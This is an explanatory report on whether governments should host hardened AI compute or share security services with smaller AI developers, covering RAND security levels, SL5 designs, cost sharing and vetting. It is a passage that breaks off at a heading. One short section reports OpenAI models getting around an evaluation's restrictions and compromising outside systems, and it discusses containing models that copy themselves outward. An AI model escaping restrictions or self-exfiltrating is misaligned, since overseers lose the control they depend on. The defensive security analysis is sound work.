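# Government-provided secure compute and shared security services for smaller AI developers

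## What secure compute is, and why governments are asked to provide it

Government-provided secure compute is the idea that a state should supply AI developers with computing hardware that foreign spies and criminals cannot easily break into, or with services that protect the hardware those developers already use. Compute means the specialized chips, and the data centers that house them, on which firms train and run AI models. Governments are asked to help because keeping out a hostile intelligence service costs a small firm about as much as a large one. The burden is therefore heaviest for smaller developers, meaning firms or laboratories that train or want to train advanced models on a fraction of the largest developers' budgets. The question is whether a state can give these developers security they could not afford alone, and what they and the public would give up in exchange.

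### Weights, training runs and security levels

A modern AI model consists mainly of numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers call these numbers the model's weights. In a training run, thousands of chips work through a huge body of data and adjust the weights step by step until the model does well at its task. This run is the expensive part of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organization RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023.

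Using a stolen copy costs very little by comparison. The thief needs chips to run the model, but RAND put the price of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the developer's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

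Thieves may also want algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, which they can take without touching the weights. RAND has since written a separate framework for these insights. The weights of a frontier model (one at or near the limit of what current systems can do) fill terabytes of storage, so a defender has some chance of noticing someone copying them out. An insight can be as small as a few lines of code or an idea in an engineer's head. Hosting compute in a hardened building therefore protects weights, which never need to leave it, much better than knowledge that staff take home.

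To compare defenses, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each class as the protection a system needs to stop that class. It then drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures a system would probably need to reach it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, established cloud data centers |
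| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying the weights hard, attack tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies, who can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers of defense |
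| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, a handful in all | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. SL4 adds confidential computing, hardware protection that keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, so the machine's operator cannot read it. RAND describes an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand attack. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

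In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a technical standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker at that level has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades. Their proposed defenses include a network with no outside connections (an air gap), rooms built to the rules for handling secret intelligence, and enclaves for the weights that each sit within a single building. They began with the measures that take longest, such as construction and hardware procurement, because no firm can add these on short notice.

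The scale is based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, in which case a smaller developer would hardly need a state's help. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, so that help would achieve little. The case for secure compute depends on the truth lying somewhere between these views, which is RAND's own conclusion.

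The latest public estimate of leading developers' security dates from December 4, 2026, when the Financial Times reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which relays the Reuters account, attributes the rating to two unnamed people and says Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, says in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that neither is fully at SL3. According to the same article, Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level.

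Earlier estimates are similar. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts them at roughly SL3 with a few SL4 measures, such as letting only approved programs run. All of these ratings are informal and concern the leading companies. Smaller developers have had far less scrutiny, but there is no obvious reason they would score higher.

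### Three forms of help

Under state-hosted compute, a government owns or controls a hardened site where outside developers run their work as tenants. This is the most ambitious kind of help, and several groups have drawn up designs for such sites.

A government can also leave the compute in private hands and either pay to harden it or offer the owners benefits on condition that they harden it. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed the second approach in a submission on the US government's AI Action Plan. It would create "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, where federal agencies would speed up permits, give priority on scarce equipment such as transformers, and help finance power plants. In return, firms would have to meet security requirements, starting from existing federal standards. The institute concedes that those standards do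 not fully cover the most sophisticated attackers. Thiergart has similarly suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to firms that reach a given security level.

The remaining form, shared security services, reaches developers wherever their compute is. The Institute for Progress wants the government to help the builders and users of advanced data centers directly with security design, staff screening, monitoring and attack testing. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, calls for classified threat briefings, regularly updated guidance, a lead federal agency, and a center where AI firms exchange threat information. Its model is a Department of Energy program for sharing cyber threat information with electricity companies.

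For a smaller developer, these are very different offers. It will never build a 5-gigawatt cluster, so it would gain from a Special Compute Zone only by renting compute from a company that does. Threat briefings can reach a firm of any size, but the firm must still pay for its own walls and guards. Only hosting relieves the developer of the cost of the site.

Secure compute is meant for models whose theft would do serious damage, and it differs from the ordinary public compute that many governments already offer. The National AI Research Resource in the United States, still a pilot when the Institute for Progress described it, is a public-private collaboration that gives researchers access to computing they could not otherwise afford. Such programs subsidize chips without making them more secure, so a startup that trains a model on them saves money, but its weights are about as easy to steal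 as before. That is fine for much academic work, and, as RAND notes, weights that a developer plans to publish do not need protection from theft.

### Why size matters

A perimeter, a guard force, a round-the-clock monitoring team and a laboratory for checking hardware are largely fixed costs, meaning they do not grow with the amount a firm produces. Economies of scale are the savings from spreading such costs over more output. Suppose, for illustration, that resisting a state attacker costs $200 million a year. This would add 2 percent to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, and 50 percent to the costs of one that spends $400 million. If ten developers of the smaller size shared one site, each would pay $20 million, or 5 percent. The real saving would be smaller, because some costs rise with the number of staff or projects, and others stay with the developer wherever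 its chips are.

The market already provides much of the shared security needed at the lower levels. RAND notes that organizations get a range of protections by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and that its SL1 benchmark relies on the cloud providers' data centers for physical security. A smaller developer that rents from a large cloud company therefore gets much of SL1 and some of SL2 for its ordinary rent. Being small is a greater disadvantage at higher levels. RAND says that measures above SL3 require real sacrifices in productivity and convenience, and may require changes to how data centers are set up. Commercial clouds have had little reason to sell that level of security to startups.

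### The market-failure argument

A firm's inability to afford something does not by itself justify public funding. Advocates of state help also argue that the market supplies too little AI security, even among firms that could pay. The Institute for Progress calls this "a clear market failure". The argument has two premises.

One premise is that most of the harm from a theft falls on people other than the model's owner. A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can keep selling access. If a foreign military uses the stolen copy to find weaknesses in power grids, or a terrorist group uses it to work on a pathogen, the victims have no connection to the firm and the damage does not appear in its accounts. RAND similarly distinguishes the commercial motive to secure models, which has always existed, from the security of the broader public, which may require stronger protection.

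The other premise is that a firm falls behind if it invests in strong security and its competitors don't. Strong security takes time as well as money. Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access could slow the development of models, and Thiergart expects that the strict compartments of secret government programs would reduce an AI firm's productivity prohibitively. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the summary of a talk, estimates that achieving SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that reach an early threshold in automating AI research, but says that the frontier field as a whole must take this on. A company has an obvious interest in saying that it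 will act when everyone else does, but its position is also consistent with what the premise predicts.

One objection is that firms already want to protect their property. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model knows it is valuable, and Anthropic says it has invested significantly in guarding its weights. Developers also bear some of the harm when states steal their models. The Cipher Brief piece describes how a foreign competitor could use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones and undercut the original developer.

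The reply is strongest at the lower levels. RAND's attackers for SL3 include industrial espionage organizations, criminals and disgruntled employees, so SL3 is roughly what a firm would buy if it cared only about its own property. The leading firms appear to be at about that level. Firms' own interests begin to fall short of the public's at SL4, where the attackers are states and the additional harm is mostly public. This pattern fits the market-failure argument but does not prove it, since firms might also be stuck near SL3 because the higher levels are technically hard. RAND said that nobody could reach SL5 at any price in 2024. Weak incentives and technical difficulty probably both play a part.

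A market failure in AI security could justify regulation instead of state-hosted compute. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A rule that bound every developer would remove the penalty for moving first and cost the treasury little. But a mandate to reach SL4 would impose a fixed cost that the largest firms can pay and a startup probably cannot. Public provision would let governments impose the rule without losing the smaller firms, which seems to be the best argument for aiming it at them in particular. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further on the government's role, arguing that Washington must treat the security of leading labs as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision."

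Developers also need some things they cannot buy. A private firm cannot look up a job applicant in classified files, and it learns about a planned attack only if an intelligence agency tells it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether firms will need classified contracts or new legal powers. However, government vetting may suit the industry poorly. Thiergart argues that US clearances are too slow for it and that a very large share of its technical staff are not US citizens, so firms would lose people they cannot replace if the usual rules applied.

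Not all smaller developers need secure compute or shared security services. A firm whose best model trails the frontier holds little that a state could not get elsewhere, since many capable models are free to download. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that the best open models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that is right, strong protection is worth paying for only when a smaller developer is close to the frontier or works on something specialized and dangerous, such as biological design, and there may be few such developers. Thiergart notes that espionage still has a purpose when models are free, because a rival state that has caught up has more reason to sabotage a training run.

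### Keeping AI systems in

In 2026, secure compute gained a second purpose, which is to contain AI models as well as keep attackers out. Tom's Hardware reports that in July, OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to outside organizations. An air gap and tight limits on outgoing data help with both purposes. Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against states to overlap substantially with defenses against AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems, though their first draft contains no measures specific to such models. Thiergart thinks containment can only delay systems far more capable than people.

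### What evidence there is

Nobody has publicly reported training a frontier model at a state-hosted secure site, so there is no known case that shows whether smaller developers used such a site, what they paid, or whether the model weights stayed secure. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

Designs and expert judgment are the most plentiful kinds of evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including lab decision-makers, data center operators and national security leaders, who are working out what SL5 requires. They know the subject, and a number of them work for organizations that would build, use or oversee such a site. RAND's report covers only measures that AI organizations can take themselves, not government action, so the most widely used framework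 in the field doesn't assess whether sharing works. Cost reasoning like that above can show which expenses tenants might split. Economists can use formal models of how competing firms would respond to work out whether cheaper security would draw in more developers and speed up the race between them.

Evidence on how such a program might operate comes from similar arrangements. Governments have for years run secret work on separate parts of commercial clouds, let companies use national laboratories, offered public AI computing, and provided security services to private firms. Statistical studies and audits of publicly funded chip consortia have tested whether shared facilities help small members as much as large ones, and existing laws and contracts set what a host may see and take. Each of these lacks some feature of the proposal. For instance, the clouds mostly serve government customers,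 and the public AI computers are not hardened against attacks by states.

Even a working site would not quickly show whether it was secure, because its tenants' weights could be stolen years before anyone noticed. Many national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them.

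## Proposals and designs for a national secure AI facility

Several American groups have published plans for an AI site that could withstand attacks by a foreign state. Most are policy outlines, and only two cover the engineering in depth. Some of the same people worked on several of these documents, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, wrote the main plan for a state-owned site and is a senior author of a 2026 survey of expert priorities. Staff of Irregular, a security company that works for AI labs, helped run that survey and contributed to the SL5 Standard.

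### A site built in stages

The Institute for Progress published Nevo's plan, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, in 2025. Nevo argues that no existing facility can make full use of a frontier model while defending it against a top-priority state operation, and that nobody is likely to build one without the US government.

The work would begin with a feasibility study by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a federal office for AI testing and standards), the Defense Department and the Energy Department. They would check whether existing government or commercial buildings could be retrofitted, write construction requirements, and determine what legal powers and operating model the site would need.

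The Defense or Energy Department would then fund small pilots that run trained models (inference) but do no pretraining, the long first run that gives a model most of its ability. The pilots would test SL5 components, train staff and expose design problems while they are still easy to fix. They would also host sensitive jobs for government clients and, as an "emergency" measure, take in any model found after training to need SL5 protection.

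Full-scale construction would follow and would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites, and partners would help operate them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Intelligence agencies would provide counterintelligence, and entry would be limited to vetted people who are needed on site.

IFP presents the program as a way to create options. The government would develop the means to reach SL5 within two or three years without obliging anyone to use them, so the program would not in itself slow AI development. That argument works well for research, vetting procedures and small pilots, but less well for a full-scale site, because chips lose most of their value in a few years whether or not anyone trains on them.

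The plan does not specify the site's computing capacity or whether the tens of billions include chips. A separate IFP report on powering data centers, part of its *Compute in America* series, puts the cluster that trained GPT-4 at 25,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each, and the capital cost of a later data center at about $45,000 per chip. At those rates, a gigawatt of computing would cost roughly $37 billion, before the extra expense of SL5. The same report cites leaked plans by Microsoft and OpenAI for a single 5-gigawatt machine by 2028. A state site of about a gigawatt would thus be too small for the leading firms' largest runs but ample for a smaller developer. Nevo does not draw that conclusion, and names "frontier AI labs" as the developers to work with.

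### Running a model and training one

The most detailed work on an inference site is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for models that have finished training. The design has three main elements:

- Partitioning divides the system into compartments, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others.
- Data diodes are links that physically carry data one way only. A common type has a light source at one end of a fiber and only a detector at the other, so no software fault can reverse it.
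- Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a component meets its specification in every case the specification covers, where ordinary testing tries only a sample. RAND wants it for the protocols that move data between compartments.

The designers work from the concept down to the circuit and leave out every feature the site does not need, because each extra feature gives attackers another possible way in and makes the proofs longer.

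An inference site still has to let questions in and answers out, so an attacker who corrupts its software could try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) addresses this with a hardware cap on how fast data can leave. The time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the permitted rate. At a cap of 1 megabit per second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about six months, while the same link could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second. A service with a hundred times that traffic would need a cap a hundred times higher, and the weights could be copied out in under two days. The SL5 Standard acknowledges that the method works only while the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. The cap suits a research group or a government office better than a popular public product.

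RAND acknowledges that its design limits connectivity, fixes the software and allows few people into the building. It therefore recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilots, but not for general use. It also says that they can be built today with proven technology. This is compatible with its 2024 judgment that nobody could yet reach SL5, because that judgment concerned whole AI organizations rather than a building that does a single job.

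Training is harder to secure than inference. An inference site can run the same approved program on the same weights for months. During training, the weights change at every step, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, and engineers inspect the run, alter the code and restart it after faults. The site must also take in an enormous amount of outside data, which may contain text or code that an attacker planted to corrupt the model. A one-way link into the site stops secrets from leaving but still lets the poisoned data in. Thiergart and colleagues require operators to hold all outside data in a separate staging area and screen it, but they concede that the best available screening does not stop sophisticated adversaries.

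Under both RAND's design and the pilot in Nevo's plan, developers would therefore train their models elsewhere. Moving a finished model into the secure facility would not help if someone had already copied it during training.

### What the SL5 Standard asks of a training site

Thiergart and colleagues' design for training puts a small, very strict zone inside a larger one. The outer network is cut off from the internet but may span several buildings, and researchers can use it to try out ideas quickly on confined machines. The inner zone contains the enclaves that hold the weights. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. They hope most research can go on outside the enclaves at close to normal speed, but no lab has publicly shown that it can.

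The physical rules come largely from the standard that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and wireless devices are banned. Staff enter through interlocking doors, two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. Racks that process the most sensitive models need shielding that cuts radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because eavesdroppers can learn secrets from those emissions.

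The chips must also block the host computer from reading their memory, encrypt what they send to one another, and prove which software they are running. Manufacturers have to design in these features before production, so buyers must ask for them years ahead. Small developers have little influence over a chip company's plans, but a government buying for many tenants would probably have more. Advocates of a shared site could emphasize this argument more.

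Some of the open questions would matter less to a small tenant. The paper leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves against attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If not, large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted physical drives, and training spread over several sites might be infeasible. A developer whose training run fits in one building can ignore this problem.

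The draft has other gaps that affect everyone. It does not specify the cap on outgoing data, has no agreed way to vet non-US citizens, and leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time. It also lets a company's own security chief certify the site, but raises the question of whether that certification would mean much compared with government accreditation. A government host would settle that question, and could also obtain encryption equipment that the National Security Agency reserves for government bodies and their contractors.

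A government building a secure AI facility would have few established standards to follow. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts, reports that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* similarly finds that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. To begin addressing this gap, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026, with a threat analysis and basic recommendations. The IAPS report also notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems, so state ownership alone does not prove that a facility is secure.

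### Keeping rival tenants apart

A shared site would bring together competing companies. Thiergart and colleagues write for a single organization protecting its own secrets, and IFP does not say how its partners would be kept separate. However, most parts of a solution are in their documents and in work on confidential computing.

The simplest measure is to give each tenant its own enclave, with its own chips, approved code and cap on outgoing data. Confidential computing can add protection against whoever runs the machines, in the following steps:

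1. The tenant encrypts its weights before they reach the site.
2. Each chip uses a key that its manufacturer built in to prove what it is and which software it runs.
3. The tenant checks the proof and releases the decryption key to that chip alone.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the host computer cannot read, and encrypts any results before they leave.

An Anthropic paper on confidential inference describes a similar problem with three parties. The model owner and the data owner each want to keep their secrets without having to trust anyone else, and the host wants to assure both that it cannot see their weights or data. A scheme that keeps out the host should also prevent most attacks by a neighboring tenant, who has less control over the machines than the host.

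The protection is incomplete, though. The chip must still hold the weights in readable form while it computes because, in Anthropic's judgment, methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical at this scale. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the host's main processor instead of on the AI chip itself, and vendors exclude physical attacks from their security claims. Such attacks are a concern in a shared building, where a neighbor's equipment may be in the next rack and an attacker can infer secrets from a machine's power use or radio emissions. Shielded racks would help, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether enclaves need separation by rack, room or building, and how to isolate power and cooling systems that serve more than one secure area.

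People are harder to separate than machines. If each tenant's engineers may enter the secure zone, rivals will work in the same space. If only the site's staff may enter, the same technicians will see how every tenant sets up its runs and can take that knowledge to the next job, which encryption does not prevent.

The degree of separation also determines how much tenants can save. Companies in neighboring racks could share almost everything except the chips. If each needed its own building, they would share little more than the fence, the guards, the power supply and the accreditation process.

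### Private sites with public conditions

A government could instead let companies build their own sites and attach security conditions. The Special Compute Zones that IFP proposes would offer companies faster access to power in return for meeting such conditions. IFP estimates that electricity costs only about 5 percent as much per year as the chips that use it, so cheaper power would be a weak inducement. Speed is worth far more, because expensive chips sit idle without power and a new transmission line takes ten years on average. If every firm that wants fast power has to accept the same security terms, none of them falls behind the others by accepting.

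Based on the chip figures above, a cluster of the zones' minimum size would cost close to $190 billion, which rules out smaller developers. Even the largest firms lose the incentive if they can find power elsewhere, and IFP notes that Gulf states are courting AI companies with cheap energy and state investment funds.

Federal land is already going to AI data centers on a similar pattern. NNSA (2026), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, announced in July that it had chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt AI data center with its own power source at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* describes a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Kentucky, which the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate with more than $100 billion of private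 money. These commercial developments are much closer to Special Compute Zones than to Nevo's government-owned site, and being on federal land does not make a data center SL5. RAND was still urging stakeholders in August 2026 to "initiate detailed design and prototyping" for a pilot of the kind Nevo proposed, which suggests that little had started in public, though classified work is possible.

Someone has to set and enforce the conditions. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, examines seven American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and derives four models for AI. The ratings below are the researchers' judgments.

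| Model | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress passes a law covering all high-risk developers; a new institute inspects, tests and penalizes them | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want government customers must meet one of three tiers of requirements | Medium | Medium | Medium |
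| Industry-led certification | A consortium sets standards, and outside auditors check the members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with collaboration | Firms choose their own practices; government shares intelligence, attack testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could create barriers for small firms, and propose requirements proportionate to a firm's risk and its capacity to comply. But a high-risk firm may also have little capacity. A startup with a dangerous AI model is as attractive to a foreign spy as a large company with the same model, and a lighter rule would only make the model easier to steal. None of the four models involves hosting, but hosting fits best with the strictest, since a firm that could not meet the standard on its own might meet it as a tenant. The last model comes closest to shared security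 services. It costs smaller developers nothing, but Mitch and colleagues expect it to provide the least security.

### What the experts ranked, and how long they expect it to take

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a poll on these ideas. More than 20 experts took part. Five gave early interviews, 14 rated possible projects for importance at a workshop, and seven others estimated the effort each would take. Among 68 projects, "public-private partnerships for large investments in secure AI solutions" ranked sixth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 0.17. The most cost-effective project, a free online collection of security guidance, scored 2.29.

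Both results are fragile. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. With 14 raters, one person moving from 4 to 5 raises a project's average by more than six points. The top ten projects span fewer than 12 points, so two people could have reordered them.

The cost-effectiveness score is a project's importance divided by the product of the effort it needs and one more than the number of existing projects in its area. This favors small projects in areas where little is being done. The online collection ranked first although the experts gave it an average importance of 8.75, against 38.5 for partnerships. The formula also gives a new project an equal share of the value in its area, whatever its size, which is a poor way to judge a facility that costs billions.

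The item also covered research funding and subsidies, so it was much broader than a shared site. Two shared services were scored separately. Government help with background checks rated lower for importance, at 24.2, but nearly three times higher for cost-effectiveness. Sharing threat intelligence came second for importance and scored slightly below partnerships for cost-effectiveness. These results give some support for starting with vetting, but they do not show whether a hosted site is worth its price.

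Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, while SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. These figures come from the text of the chapter on partnerships, not from the panel. The one-year estimate for SL3 looks optimistic for small firms, since the latest press accounts put even the leading labs at or just below that level.

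The five-year estimate for SL5 also conflicts with other timetables. The task force behind the SL5 Standard wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. RAND says its proposed inference sites can be built now. The timetables differ partly because they cover different things. A single building that runs a fixed model could plausibly be ready years before an organization that trains new models with hundreds of vetted staff and custom chips. But the task force's date covers the larger goal, so the task force will miss it if the five-year estimate is right.

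The paper discloses substantial conflicts of interest. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells attack testing and security assessments to AI labs and governments, and two of them are founders and shareholders. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The disclosure lists public-private partnerships among the recommendations that could enlarge the company's market. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded a startup that makes monitoring tools for AI agents, a business less related to secure sites. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias in the method. That is good practice, but it cannot correct for the researchers recruiting the panel largely through their own professional networks.

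### Whether smaller developers figure in these plans

The proposals barely cover smaller developers. IFP wants to coordinate with frontier labs, chip makers and cloud companies, and the zones it proposes are for "top AI labs". Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own research and would earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. Mitch and colleagues discuss small firms, but as companies that regulation might hurt.

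The SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so a tenant could train a model there and use it internally but could not sell it to ordinary customers from inside. A large company might accept this for its most dangerous model and earn its revenue from others. A startup with one good model could keep it inside and sell a weaker one, if customers wanted it. Otherwise, the startup would have to give up most of its customers or move the weights to a commercial cloud and lose the facility's protection.

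The emergency refuge for models that prove dangerous after training, a minor feature of IFP's pilot stage, is the proposal that best suits small developers. A large lab might have its own secure enclave by then, but a startup that unexpectedly produced a model with, say, serious biological capabilities would have nowhere secure to put it. The plan does not specify who would decide whether a model qualified, who would pay for keeping it there, or whether the developer could take it out again.

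## Which security costs a shared facility removes and which stay with the developer

When a developer moves its training runs into a hardened site, its staff, offices, laptops and source code remain outside, where spies can still reach them. Tenants can split the facility security cost, which covers the site, the hardware and the networks. Each developer still bears the residual security cost of protecting what stays outside. How much a shared facility helps a smaller developer depends on how its security costs divide between the two.

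IAPS draws almost the same line by defining data center security as security that depends on decisions about planning, building and running a data center, excluding decisions about developing or deploying models. Nevo also lists facilities and personnel as separate tasks for different agencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that closing the gaps in weight security would take substantial investment in hardware, software, personnel and facilities. A host can take over much of the spending on hardware and facilities, but far less on software and personnel.

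### What a host can supply

RAND's SL4 benchmark adds 41 measures to those of the lower levels. Twelve protect the weights directly, for example by isolating their storage, limiting outgoing data in hardware and adding guards, and a host could supply almost all of them. The other 29 mostly concern the surrounding organization, including its software, suppliers, staff and security team, and many would remain wholly or partly the tenant's job. These counts don't show how costs would be split, since one shielded building may cost more than a dozen staff policies.

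| Area | What a host can supply | What the tenant still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Walls, guards, alarms, sweeps for hidden devices | Secure its own offices |
| Machines | Inspected chips, shielded racks, encrypted links | Write and test the code that runs on them |
| Networks | Isolation, limits on outgoing data, access logs | Protect laptops, email and source code |
| People | Vetting of the site's staff, escorts for visitors | Vet, train and monitor its own employees |
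| Training data | A separate area and tools for screening | Choose sources and judge what the tools flag |
| Finished model | Protection while the model stays on site | Protection wherever the model serves customers |

The host pays for most of the large items that can't be bought in part, such as a guard force or a laboratory for inspecting chips. A host can also deal with several vendors at once, which matters because IAPS is especially concerned about weaknesses for which vendors share responsibility. IAPS notes that building protections in at the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, but a startup that rents a few thousand chips arrives long after the builders have made those choices.

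Some measures need work from both the host and its tenants, such as the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND expects from SL3 upward. A host could write one interface for all its tenants, but training a model, fine-tuning it and studying its inner workings require different kinds of access, so each tenant would have to adapt its code. The host can also enforce a rule that two people must approve every sensitive command, but the tenant has to decide which of its engineers can give that approval.

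Moving into a shared facility would end some risky habits, such as researchers keeping weights on their own hardware outside any data center, which Thiergart noted still sometimes happens. However, RAND warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for gaps elsewhere, because different kinds of attack can each lead to the weights independently. For example, a developer in a physically secure facility can still have its model stolen if someone bribes an engineer.

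### Vetting and watching the developer's own staff

According to an applicant's guide from RAND, the US government vets people to decide whether they are fit for employment, may hold a position of public trust, or may receive a security clearance or hold a sensitive position. This vetting covers people who work for the government or on its behalf. A private developer's employees usually do neither, so the developer has to set up its own vetting.

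Thiergart and colleagues describe how a developer would screen its staff at SL5. The developer assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems. Every employee fills in a private equivalent of the form that US clearance applicants complete, and the developer checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use. It also interviews staff at the two highest levels, along with their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest. Staff with more access have more obligations, ranging from an ordinary confidentiality agreement to reporting foreign contacts, giving notice of travel and accepting restrictions on later employment.

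Some of this cost rises with headcount, but much of it does not. Whether it has 50 employees or 5,000, a developer needs investigators, lawyers who know the employment rules in each jurisdiction, and a team that responds to warning signs. The SL5 Standard's two-person rule also sets a minimum. A tenant that used its own employees to meet the rule around the clock would need at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness. The host could provide the staff instead, but the tenant would then have to trust them.

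RAND's framework for protecting know-how has the strictest nationality rule. At its top level, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, limit access to people inside a single national clearance system, such as cleared US persons, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on a possible national AI program, asserts that "a large fraction" of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, and treats this as a security problem. Thiergart has a similar impression of the workforce but worries more about losing it. Both descriptions are rough, and the burden of the rule on a given firm would depend on the actual share of foreign nationals among its researchers.

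Such a rule would probably hurt small teams most. A large company can assign its cleared employees to the protected model and give everyone else other work, but a firm with 30 researchers and one model may have no other work for them. A government could run some of the background checks, but the firm would still have to watch its staff day to day and replace anyone who failed.

### Offices, laptops and code

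Hosted compute also does not settle where the tenant's researchers work. Thiergart and colleagues allow the SL5 network to reach remote offices, for example in San Francisco, but every connected office must meet the same physical rules as the data center. These include soundproofing and guards who respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if staff leave secret material out, or 15 minutes if they lock it away. A tenant would have to move its researchers to the site or build an office that meets these rules near their homes. The office would bring back some of the facility cost that hosting was meant to remove.

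Below SL5, attackers can still get in through ordinary offices and home computers. RAND traces the breach of LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, to media software on an employee's personal computer, which had a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Guards and shielded racks at a data center would not have prevented either attack. A host can refuse connections from badly maintained devices, but the developer still has to buy, update and monitor its own devices.

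Responsibility for source code also stays with the tenant. The host could lower tenants' costs by providing a shared system that tests and signs code before it runs alongside the weights. Each tenant's engineers would still have to write code that passes and fix code that fails.

### Algorithmic insights

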